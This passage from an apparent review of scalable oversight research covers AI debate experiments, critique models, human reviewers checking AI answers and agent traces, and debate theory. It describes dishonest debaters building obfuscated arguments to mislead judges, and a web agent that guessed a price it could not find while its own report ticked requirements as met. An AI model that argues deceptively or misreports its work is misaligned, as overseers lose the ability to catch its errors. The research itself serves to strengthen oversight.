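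| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Allowing one or two checks made both judges worse. A judge who used evidence well would not expect to lose accuracy this way, because it could ignore any uninformative answer. One of the two main problems in the transcripts was that the judge sometimes checked a statement by the honest debater that was right in substance but included a detail missing from the page. In one debate, the page recorded that a government had paid a fine, and the judge asked whether it had paid "without dispute". The page did not mention whether there was a dispute, but the checking model answered no, which damaged the honest debater's case.

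In other debates, the judge confirmed something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, and then trusted that debater's conclusion. This was the main problem for the weaker judge, while the stronger one was more often misled by the checking model's answers about the honest side. Better instructions for the checking model might fix those answers. The judge also needs to be able to choose claims that would decide the question, and human judges can lack this skill too.

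The results for up to five checks come from 318 debates per judge, three on each of 106 questions. The test with 20 checks covered only 39 debates. An error rate of up to about 7% could easily have produced no errors in so few debates, so the test cannot show that 20 checks are better than no checks.

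## Do critiques and other AI help save a judge's time without losing accuracy?

The AI judges who could check a few claims often picked ones that would not settle the question. With a critique, the judge doesn't have to choose what to check, because the critique lists places where the answer may be wrong. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a user asked for a function that would open files only if they were in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code tested whether the file's location began with that name. A reviewer might try one file inside the folder and one outside it, see the code handle both correctly, and approve it. An AI critic pointed out that a folder with a similar name could also pass the test. The reviewer can then confirm the bug by trying a file in "/safedir2", which might take a minute.

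### What a list of flaws saves and costs

Suppose a reviewer needs 40 minutes to search a program and finds a serious bug, if there is one, 60% of the time. An AI critic lists five alleged bugs, and each takes three minutes to check. The serious bug is on the list 80% of the time, and when it is, the reviewer recognises it as real 90% of the time. Checking the list takes 15 minutes and catches the bug 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), so the reviewer is faster and more accurate. If the reviewer then did the full search, the whole review would take 55 minutes and catch the bug about 89% of the time, assuming the search works as well on bugs the first check missed.

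False alarms use up some of the time saved. If the program has only one bug, at least four of the five claims are false, and checking those four takes 12 of the 15 minutes. Checking a list of 14 claims would take longer than the search it was meant to replace. False alarms can also reduce accuracy. If the reviewer accepts one false claim in 20, they would reject 23% of sound programs when given five false claims about each, and 54% when given 15.

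A list can also leave out the flaw that matters. If it included the serious bug only half the time, a reviewer who treated the list as complete, a form of satisficing, would catch the bug 45% of the time, compared with 60% when searching without help. To get back to 60%, the reviewer would have to find 27% of the remaining bugs independently, which is less than half the success rate of the original search. So even a brief search after checking the list could make up for a mediocre critic.

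### Critiques of summaries and code

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Paid labellers read a passage and a summary of some aspect of it, then wrote down every flaw they could find. Half also saw up to eight critiques by an AI model, sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was. Another labeller had deliberately hidden a flaw in some summaries, so the researchers knew of at least one flaw to look for in those.

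Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. Mistaken critiques did little to make labellers' own criticisms less valid. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of assisted labellers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labellers. Assisted labellers also made more valid criticisms per summary, averaging 0.96 compared with 0.62.

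The critiques did not save time. Labellers took about as long with them as without, or slightly longer because they had more to write down, but they found about 50% more valid flaws. The instructions may explain why the critiques didn't save time. Labellers had no time limit, and Saunders and colleagues asked them to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. A reviewer who could stop after finding one serious flaw might have saved some time.

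Labellers seem to have searched less on their own when they had a list of flaws from the model. Assisted labellers reported about 50% more flaws in total than unassisted labellers, but they took about as many from the model as unassisted labellers found. They therefore reported roughly half as many from their own reading. Part of this drop is harmless, since a labeller doesn't need to write out a flaw that is already on the list. But assisted labellers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

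A short list of flaws is also weak evidence that an answer is sound. Saunders and colleagues found that even large models may have relevant knowledge about an answer's flaws that they leave out of their critiques.

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested a stronger critic on code. They had used RLHF to train this model, CriticGPT, to point out bugs in ChatGPT's answers. Assisted reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments already in their review, and could keep, delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, but less often added new ones.

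People who used the critic wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were no more comprehensive than the critic's own, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The human reviewers therefore mainly removed false alarms and added little that the critic had missed. McAleese and colleagues did not compare how long the reviews took, so their study does not show whether the critic made reviewing faster.

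They did measure the tradeoff between missing bugs and inventing them. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. To control the balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. With different bonuses, CriticGPT criticised between two and five passages on average. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI present the bonus as a way to choose how aggressively the critic looks for problems, but they do not know which balance is best for training AI systems. They also acknowledge that they trained the critic on quite short answers. A reviewer with little time would probably want a shorter list of criticisms, because claims that nobody has time to check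 cannot help.

Critiques can also help reviewers choose which answers to recheck. McAleese and colleagues ran a version of their critic on ChatGPT training examples that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, second reviewers who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. At those rates, a reviewer would examine about four flagged answers to find one they would mark down, compared with about 17 answers without the critic. Nobody knew for certain which answers were flawed, so some of the difference could come from critiques that persuaded reviewers to mark down good answers.

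### Checking an answer the judge already believes

A critique gives the judge reasons to doubt an answer, whereas much AI help shows the judge the AI's answer and an argument for it before the judge has checked anything. People tend to look for evidence that fits what they already believe (*confirmation bias*).

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language called Lojban. Participants could question a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an early model, and knew it was usually but not always right. It answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. After a median of about seven minutes per question, people were right 71% of the time, up from 55% before they consulted the chatbot. Someone who accepted the chatbot's answer every time would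 have scored 75%.

The results imply that people answered correctly on about 38% of the questions the chatbot got wrong, but answered incorrectly on about 18% of those it got right. The chatbot was right three times as often as it was wrong, so people lost more correct answers than they gained. Checking can lower accuracy whenever an AI is usually right and the checker is not very good at telling when it is wrong.

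Half the participants had first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved. However, participants who read the arguments did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, and catching wrong answers is the most important part of an overseer's job. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

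In a second experiment, 106 freelancers had more time and could search the web. They answered 48 questions over several weeks, and aimed to spend about 20 minutes researching each. Everyone saw an answer and an argument from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had generated and ranked by importance. For a Lojban translation, the list included the two verbs that differed between the options.

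People were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help a non-expert, so anyone who followed the whole list would have spent much of the 20 minutes on unhelpful searches.

Each participant did up to 16 hours of research in total but was no more accurate than someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers in seconds. The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even in a later group paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it.

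Some non-experts could answer the questions well without AI help. Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI's answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. The scores of the 106 clustered around 75%, as they would if most people usually followed GPT-4. The group of ten was small, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random, but the result suggests that seeing an answer first may lower the scores of the best researchers and raise those of the worst.

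Recchia and colleagues also re-examined Bowman and colleagues' data, in which people using a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Some of the original success may therefore have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the chatbot's without evaluating its arguments much. But people chose how long to question the chatbot and probably asked more about the questions they found hard, which could also explain the lower accuracy.

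### Reviewing what an agent did

An AI agent that searches websites and fills in forms leaves a long record of its actions, and a person checking the result has to find the step that went wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in three studies using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

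The first study used the agent's existing display, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three participants noticed. Participants found the list of steps long and repetitive, and some doubted a result but accepted it anyway.

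In the second study, people judged finished tasks using three shorter displays. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, they reached correct verdicts 57% of the time and took 391 seconds on average. With a text summary that linked to the evidence, they were correct 63% of the time and averaged 390 seconds. With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they were correct 77% of the time but averaged 525 seconds. Each display came with different tasks, which may account for part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage that mistake, because the agent may have carried out one step of a sensible plan badly.

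The third study compared the original display with a new one that linked the checklist to the full record and highlighted the relevant evidence. Each person judged four results with each display, under a five-minute limit that the researchers did not strictly enforce. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Original display | New display |
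|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong results that people caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught wrong results about 15% faster with the new display, but they didn't catch more of them. The two additional correct verdicts were for results that were right. With so few participants, the difference in speed could be due to chance. The evidence for a rise in confidence among people who had missed an error is slightly firmer. That rise is also more worrying, because someone who feels sure is unlikely to ask for a second opinion.

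Part of the explanation is that the researchers built the checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. The display made the record easier to navigate but did not independently check whether the agent was right.

A later experiment, *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a better result by turning an agent's finished work into a diagram of its operations and the data that passed between them. In a study of 20 people, participants detected errors better with the diagram than in a condition based on prompts alone. Some of the errors were difficult or impossible to spot from the final output, so the diagram gave people information they needed. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence, which takes time that a hurried reviewer may not have.

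### Advice before or after the judge's own decision

One way to stop an AI's answer from shaping the whole inquiry is to have the judge decide before seeing it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* measured how much longer this takes. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens, using a set of rules to choose the best medicine for each patient's symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one scored 0.5 and a wrong one scored 0. The AI's suggestions averaged 0.70.

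In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some saw the AI's suggestion and a short explanation alongside the puzzle, while others saw them only after giving an initial answer, which they could then change. Half worked under time pressure, with a clock that recommended 60 seconds per patient.

| AI suggestion | Time pressure | Average score | Average time | Flawed suggestions followed |
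|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 seconds | n/a |
| Before deciding | No | 0.77 | 76 seconds | 41% |
| After deciding | No | 0.79 | 79 seconds | 36% |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 seconds | n/a |
| Before deciding | Yes | 0.74 | 41 seconds | 59% |
| After deciding | Yes | 0.76 | 55 seconds | 44% |

Without time pressure, whether people saw the suggestion before or after making their own decision made no significant difference to their score, time or reliance on flawed suggestions. Under time pressure, people who saw the suggestion first were 14 seconds faster and scored about the same, but they followed flawed suggestions more often. At these rates, they would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes, compared with about 17 for people who decided first.

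Whether the faster method is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. An emergency room might prefer to treat more patients at nearly the same accuracy. An overseer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes has more reason to worry about following 59% of its flawed suggestions.

The best order may also depend on the person. The researchers split participants into two halves by how often they followed flawed suggestions, a habit that stayed fairly stable during the session. In another group, which saw a mixture of formats, the more reliant half scored about 55% on hard puzzles under time pressure when the suggestion came first and 70% when it came second. The less reliant half did about as well either way and were faster with the suggestion first. An organisation could therefore require an initial verdict only from reviewers who tend to defer. However, this finding was exploratory and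 came from a game in which all the necessary information was on the screen.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock. After working against the clock once, they stayed fast even when it was removed. A longer deadline alone may therefore not be enough to slow down a reviewer who has learned to hurry.

### When a weaker AI judge benefits from a critic

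Developers also use AI models as judges, and a critic can help these judges too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles and then defend its answer. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In some cases, a second copy of the strong model also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal.

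The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which is out of 100 and weights performance on right and wrong answers equally. It also shows how often judges who reached correct verdicts had checked the answer themselves rather than summarising what the other models had written.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
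|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The three gains are statistically significant, though the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions. In those three pairs, the critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed its rejection rate for right answers.

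*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the experiments, describes a case where the critic changed the verdict. The task was to build a tree of *n* connected points in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposed program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*. The judge on its own retraced the examples supplied with the problem, found no error, and accepted the program. The critic stated the correct minimum and gave a case where the program failed. With three points the smallest total is five, so a total of three is impossible, but the program would try to produce it. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

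The two judges that did not benefit had a different problem. In one case, the gpt-oss critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge responded with a table of checks and confidently dismissed the objection, but one of the checks relied on a special rule for zero that was not in the code. The critic had already identified the failure, so giving it more time or having it write a longer critique would not necessarily have helped.

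In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic was also no better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both explanations therefore apply to the same pairs, and five pairs are too few to tell which matters more. The three successful judges were also among the more capable models tested.

Elasky and colleagues showed judges only the answer and the critic's opening message, leaving out all later speeches. The three successful judges did as well as they did with the full exchange, and gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Such a judge, if short of time, could have skipped the later speeches without losing accuracy.

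Michael and colleagues found that judges who stopped after one round made avoidable mistakes, but the first round of their debates contained no rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues' critic had already read the answer it was criticising, so its opening message was a kind of rebuttal, which may explain the different result. Their critics also seldom invented objections to right answers, so the strong model had few false alarms to answer. The strong model's reply might be worth reading if the critic invented bugs as often as the earlier critics in McAleese and colleagues' study did.

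### More evidence, better judgement or only more speed

A critique raises the evidence rate when it leads the judge to a flaw the judge could have found alone with more time. The alien experiment gives a rough measure of this. People who saw the AI's suggestion first scored 0.23 more than people with no help under time pressure, and 0.11 more without it. The advantage fell by about half, as one would expect if the AI was partly saving people work they could do themselves. The remaining 0.11 might reflect a higher ceiling on what people can score with the AI's help, or people without help might still have stopped too soon.

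A critique raises the accuracy ceiling only if it tells the judge something they could not have worked out but can check. For example, a programmer might never discover that an unfamiliar library handles dates in an unusual way, but could confirm it in the manual in two minutes. A judge who cannot check a claim can only trust the critic or ignore it, and trusting it makes the judge about as accurate as the critic. In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairs, the judges who saw a critique scored within three points of the critic's own score. This improves on judging alone, but someone then also has to oversee the critic's honesty and skill.

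Other kinds of help make the judge faster without adding evidence. Magentic-UI's new display repeated the agent's account in a more convenient form, and people caught the same number of wrong results with it. Saving 41 seconds per error is useful if the reviewer stays as doubtful as before and spends the time on something else, but harmful if it makes the reviewer confident enough to stop checking.

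An organisation could tell these cases apart by planting known errors in the work its reviewers check and measuring how many they catch with and without critiques, under a short and a long time limit. If the critiques help only under the short limit, they are mainly raising the evidence rate. If they help as much under the long one, they are probably raising the ceiling. If reviewers finish sooner but catch no more errors under either limit, the critiques are only saving time. Some of the planted errors should be ones the critic is known to miss, because reviewers are most likely to stop looking for those.

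## How few checks can a debate need in theory?

A critic saves a judge the most time by pointing straight to the flaw that decides the question. In theoretical models where debaters always make the best possible argument and never miss a flaw, a judge can settle questions far too large to work through alone while checking only a tiny part of the argument.

### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

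Irving and colleagues analysed debate by replacing the human judge with a computer program that has limited time. The program must finish in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Alone, the program can answer only questions it can solve in that time. If an AI system supplies an answer with evidence, the program can also settle questions whose answers are slow to find but quick to check. With two debaters who take a polynomial number of turns, it can settle every question in *PSPACE*, the class of yes-or-no questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

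One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that there are 19 primes up to 64, when there are 18. The opponent asks for separate counts for 1 to 32 and for 33 to 64. The true counts are 11 and 7, so the debater must lie about at least one to reach 19, and might claim 8 for the upper half. The opponent challenges that half, the debater splits it again, and so on. After six splits, the debater has to claim that a single number, such as 63, is prime. The judge only has to confirm that each pair of counts adds up and notice that 63 is divisible by 7. For a range of about a billion numbers, 30 splits would be enough.

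This works because the opponent always knows which half contains the false count. For an enormous range, finding that half could take more computation than any real system can do. Irving and colleagues say their complexity results are only analogies, and they do not expect trainable AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Checking one gate in a million

Polynomial time can still mean a lot of work for the judge. If the limit is the cube of the question's length, a 1,000-character question allows a billion steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count the bits the judge reads from both the question and the debate. They call the smallest number that guarantees the right verdict *debate query complexity*.

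They represent the question as a *circuit*, a network of simple gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. A method called *cross-examination* then lets the judge check a single gate:

1. Alice, who claims that the answer is no, writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob, who claims that the answer is yes, names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If Alice has written "yes" for the final gate, Bob can simply name that one.
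3. The judge reads the gate's number, Alice's output for it and its two inputs. Bob wins if the output breaks the gate's rule, or if it is the final gate and its output is "yes". Otherwise Alice wins.

Suppose the question is whether at least two of three reviewers approved a change, and the first and third did. Gate 1 outputs "yes" if the first and second both approved, and gate 2 if either of them did. Gate 3 outputs "yes" if gate 2 does and the third reviewer approved. Gate 4 gives the final answer, which is "yes" if gate 1 or gate 3 outputs "yes". To defend "no", Alice has to falsify at least one value, and might write "no" for gate 3. Bob names gate 3, and the judge sees that both its inputs are "yes", so its output should be too.

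If Alice's final answer is false, there is always a faulty gate for Bob to find, meaning one whose value does not follow from its inputs. The earliest false value in the circuit belongs to such a gate, because that gate's inputs are all true. If Alice is honest, every gate's value follows from its inputs, so she passes the check whichever gate Bob names.

Naming one gate out of *s* takes log₂(*s*) bits, rounded up. The judge then reads one output and two inputs, which gives

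bits read ≤ log₂(*s*) + 3

The four-gate example takes five bits, so the judge would do better to read the three votes. Debate saves bits only on larger circuits. In a circuit with a million gates, it takes 20 bits to name one gate and three to check it, or 23 in total, and doubling the circuit adds only one more bit. Alice still has to write down a million values, but the measure excludes the debaters' work and the length of the transcript.

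Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a method that can need slightly fewer bits than cross-examination when the circuit is shallow. The debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow back, until they reach a single bit of the original question. The judge reads their choices and that bit, which together come to at most one bit more than the circuit's depth. A circuit of 1,023 gates arranged in ten layers would need 11 bits with this method and 13 with cross-examination. But a circuit of a million gates in 1,000 layers would need 1,001 bits instead of 23.

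### The fewest bits a judge can read

A judge cannot do much better than this when the answer depends on every part of the question. The judge can use each bit it reads to choose where to look next, so a judge who reads two bits has three possible places to look, the first place and the two it could lead to. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits has at most 2^*ℓ* − 1 possible places. If the question has *n* bits and changing any one of them could change the answer, every bit must be among those places, so *ℓ* must be at least about log₂(*n*).

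For example, suppose a judge wants to know whether a file of a million bits contains an odd number of 1s. Someone working alone must read the whole file. A circuit can find the answer with 999,999 gates, so a judge with two ideal debaters needs to read at most 23 bits. The lower limit is 20. Choosing bits at random does not help much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that even a judge who may be wrong a third of the time needs at least log₂(*n*) − 3 bits, or about 17 here.

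They also show that the debaters can cross-examine the judge's own reasoning. In the original version of debate, the judge runs a polynomial-time program on the transcript. Alice can write out every step of that program, Bob can name a faulty one, and the judge can check that step without running the rest of the program. If the program has a circuit of *n*³ gates, the judge reads about 3 log₂(*n*) + 3 bits.

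Their main theorem is that a judge can decide a question by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* exactly when the question is in *PSPACE/poly*. This class is PSPACE, except that the computer may also use a hint of polynomial length, which must be the same for all questions of a given length. The hint is needed to prove that every question such a judge can decide is in the class. A judge who reads so few bits can follow a table of polynomial size that lists where to look next and what verdict to give, and this table can serve as the hint.

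Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is log₂ of a million, without the constant that multiplies the logarithm. If the judge's program had a circuit of *n*³ gates, cross-examination would take 63 bits. This is still very few, and some problems may need fewer. Showing that an efficiently solvable problem needs even log₂(*n*) + 6 bits would prove that it requires a circuit of at least 8*n* gates, but the best such lower bound they cite is about 5*n*.

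### From bits to human judgements

The number of bits is a poor guide to how long a person would take. In the million-gate example, 20 of the 23 bits only give the gate's location, so software could find the gate and display it. The judge would then spend a few seconds checking the other three bits against a simple rule. In a debate about real work, the debaters may also be able to reduce a large question to a quick check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical dispute over a large code change that narrows to one function, then to one call to a software library, and finally to which version of the library the company is running. A judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

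Other disputes end in a question that is still hard to judge. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider how people might judge whether a new AI system is pursuing a hidden goal. One step could be deciding how relevant an experiment on a different model is. Experts may disagree about this even after careful thought, yet current protocols assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer at each step. Bowkis and colleagues argue that breaking up the question is still useful if each step is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true for this kind of research.

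Combining the answers can be difficult too. Suppose ten experiments all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 20%. A judge who checks one experiment learns little about how independent the errors are.

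A short final claim may also make no sense without its context. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which people debated tricky physics questions. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In the early free-form debates, even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour did not decide reliably, partly because dishonest debaters kept changing the subject. The researchers then limited each round to a single disputed claim and arguments to 250 characters.

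The shorter claims were often ambiguous. One debate was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water, but the ice and air together do not. The debater could use whichever meaning of "iceberg" suited the claim being challenged, and a judge who looked only at that claim would not notice the switch.

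Barnes and colleagues' solution was an earlier form of cross-examination. The honest debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier round, which has no information about which claim was later attacked. If the copy defines "iceberg" as only the ice, the honest debater can show the judge that answer and challenge the step from sinking ice to an overflowing tub. The judge doesn't watch the questioning and spends time only on reading the chosen reply. Cross-examination helped in several practical examples, though the researchers thought a sufficiently evasive debater might still defeat it.

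### When the judge gets a check wrong

If the verdict depends on one judgement, a judge who gets it wrong 10% of the time will give the wrong verdict about 10% of the time, even when both debaters play perfectly. A majority vote of three such judges would reduce this to 2.8% if their errors were independent. It would help much less if the step confused all three in the same way.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, include these mistakes in the mathematics. They study a person who questions one AI system, as in consultancy, and accepts its claim only after a series of successful checks. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. In the worst case, every botched check lets the claim through, so a false claim passes with probability

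1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.97, this is 51.5%. The chance of passing falls quickly with further checks because the chances of passing each one multiply. But more checks also give the person more opportunities to reject a true claim by mistake. The table gives the worst case for a person who rejects the claim at the first failed check, assuming the AI answers every question about a true claim adequately.

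| Number of checks | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 3% |
| 3 | 14% | 9% |
| 5 | 4% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 26% |

More checking is therefore not always better, even with unlimited time. Repeating a failed check before rejecting a claim would prevent some true claims from being rejected, but it would take longer and give false claims another chance to pass.

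With a fixed budget, extra checks also leave less time for each one. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check an AI's multiplication of two large grids of numbers, using the same total effort. One person repeats the whole multiplication, while another runs five quick randomised tests that each catch a wrong product at least half the time. The checker should accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. Repeating the multiplication misses the first target because the person may make a mistake, which leads them to accept 6.2% of false claims and reject 6.2% of true ones. The five tests meet both targets, accepting 3.3% of false claims and rejecting 8.9% of true ones.

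That result depends on how mentally demanding each method is, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would also meet both targets, with a rate of 3.4% for each kind of error. Their simulations used AI models in place of people. They also describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their views of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

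Zhang and colleagues' model also shows how many more checks a judge needs without an opponent. In another of their examples, an organiser checks a conference schedule by picking requirements at random, such as the rule that no speaker can be in two rooms at once. Suppose there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one. With repeats allowed, the organiser would need 299 picks for a 95% chance of finding the broken requirement, so it would be quicker to check all 100. An opponent who knew which requirement was broken could point to it immediately.

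### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination depends on that knowledge, and a real opponent may not have it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can find the mistake. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but identifying which one would amount to finding a factor. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one can split the chosen range and repeat the argument. The honest debater therefore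 cannot reliably choose the false half every time, which is how the opponent wins the prime-counting game.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble, because an honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding factors is unusually hard. They were more concerned that people could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. To build such an argument, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats this with others. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent subclaims of this kind are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument then almost certainly contains a false claim, but even the person who built it may not know which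 one.

Rejecting every long argument would not solve the problem, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano worked out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 steps. To favour the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. If 30 steps are each 99% likely to be right and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 74%.

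A larger time budget helps the judge only if it is enough to check most of the argument. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false and nobody knows which, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would require 950 checks, which would take about 79 hours at five minutes each. With any ordinary budget, the judge's accuracy would stay limited however quickly the debaters responded.

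Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument in this situation only if it is small enough to search, or so robust that its conclusion would fail only if many steps were false. If 100 of the 1,000 steps had to be false, 20 random checks would find at least one of them 88% of the time. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses robustness to remove the need for a second debater. It considers calculations whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements in them change. If that share is 5%, a dishonest system has to falsify more than one judgement in 20 to change the result. About 59 random checks would then catch it at least 95% of the time, whether the calculation contained a thousand judgements or a million.

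### Making the debaters write everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) instead limits how much work the honest debater has to do. If solving a problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater can win with work proportional to *T* log *T*, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. For a million-step problem, log₂(*T*) is about 20, so the work is about 20 million steps times a constant.

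The debater who proposes an answer must write out the full reasoning in steps that a person could check. The opponent can redo each step and challenge any that is wrong, and the protocol calls on human judgement only after that. The number of judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. For example, a person training an AI system to draft contracts might read the same small number of sentences for a 200-page contract as for a two-page one, but the opponent would have to find the faulty sentence.

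People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the 2024 paper also covers human judgements that vary at random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes this version. At each step, Alice states the probability of the next result. Bob can stop the debate to dispute a probability, and the judge then uses human answers to decide who is right. If Bob never objects, Alice wins.

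Settling such a dispute may take many answers. For example, estimating a probability near 50% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 380 independent answers. A "constant" number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the reasoning, but it can still be large. The theorem also requires that small changes in how people answer have only a limited effect on the final result.

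Writing out every step prevents obfuscation because no step stays hidden behind a vague summary, but someone has to produce the whole argument. For a large code change, the programmer would have to document why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Some expert knowledge may not fit this format. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer but can't write an argument for it that a layperson could check at every step. An AI system that has learned from very many examples could have the same problem.

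### Rewarding an honest estimate of doubt

*Prover-estimator debate*, which appeared in June 2025, aims to avoid both obfuscation and the need to write everything out. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, without having to find a flaw. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They break that subclaim down in the next round, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

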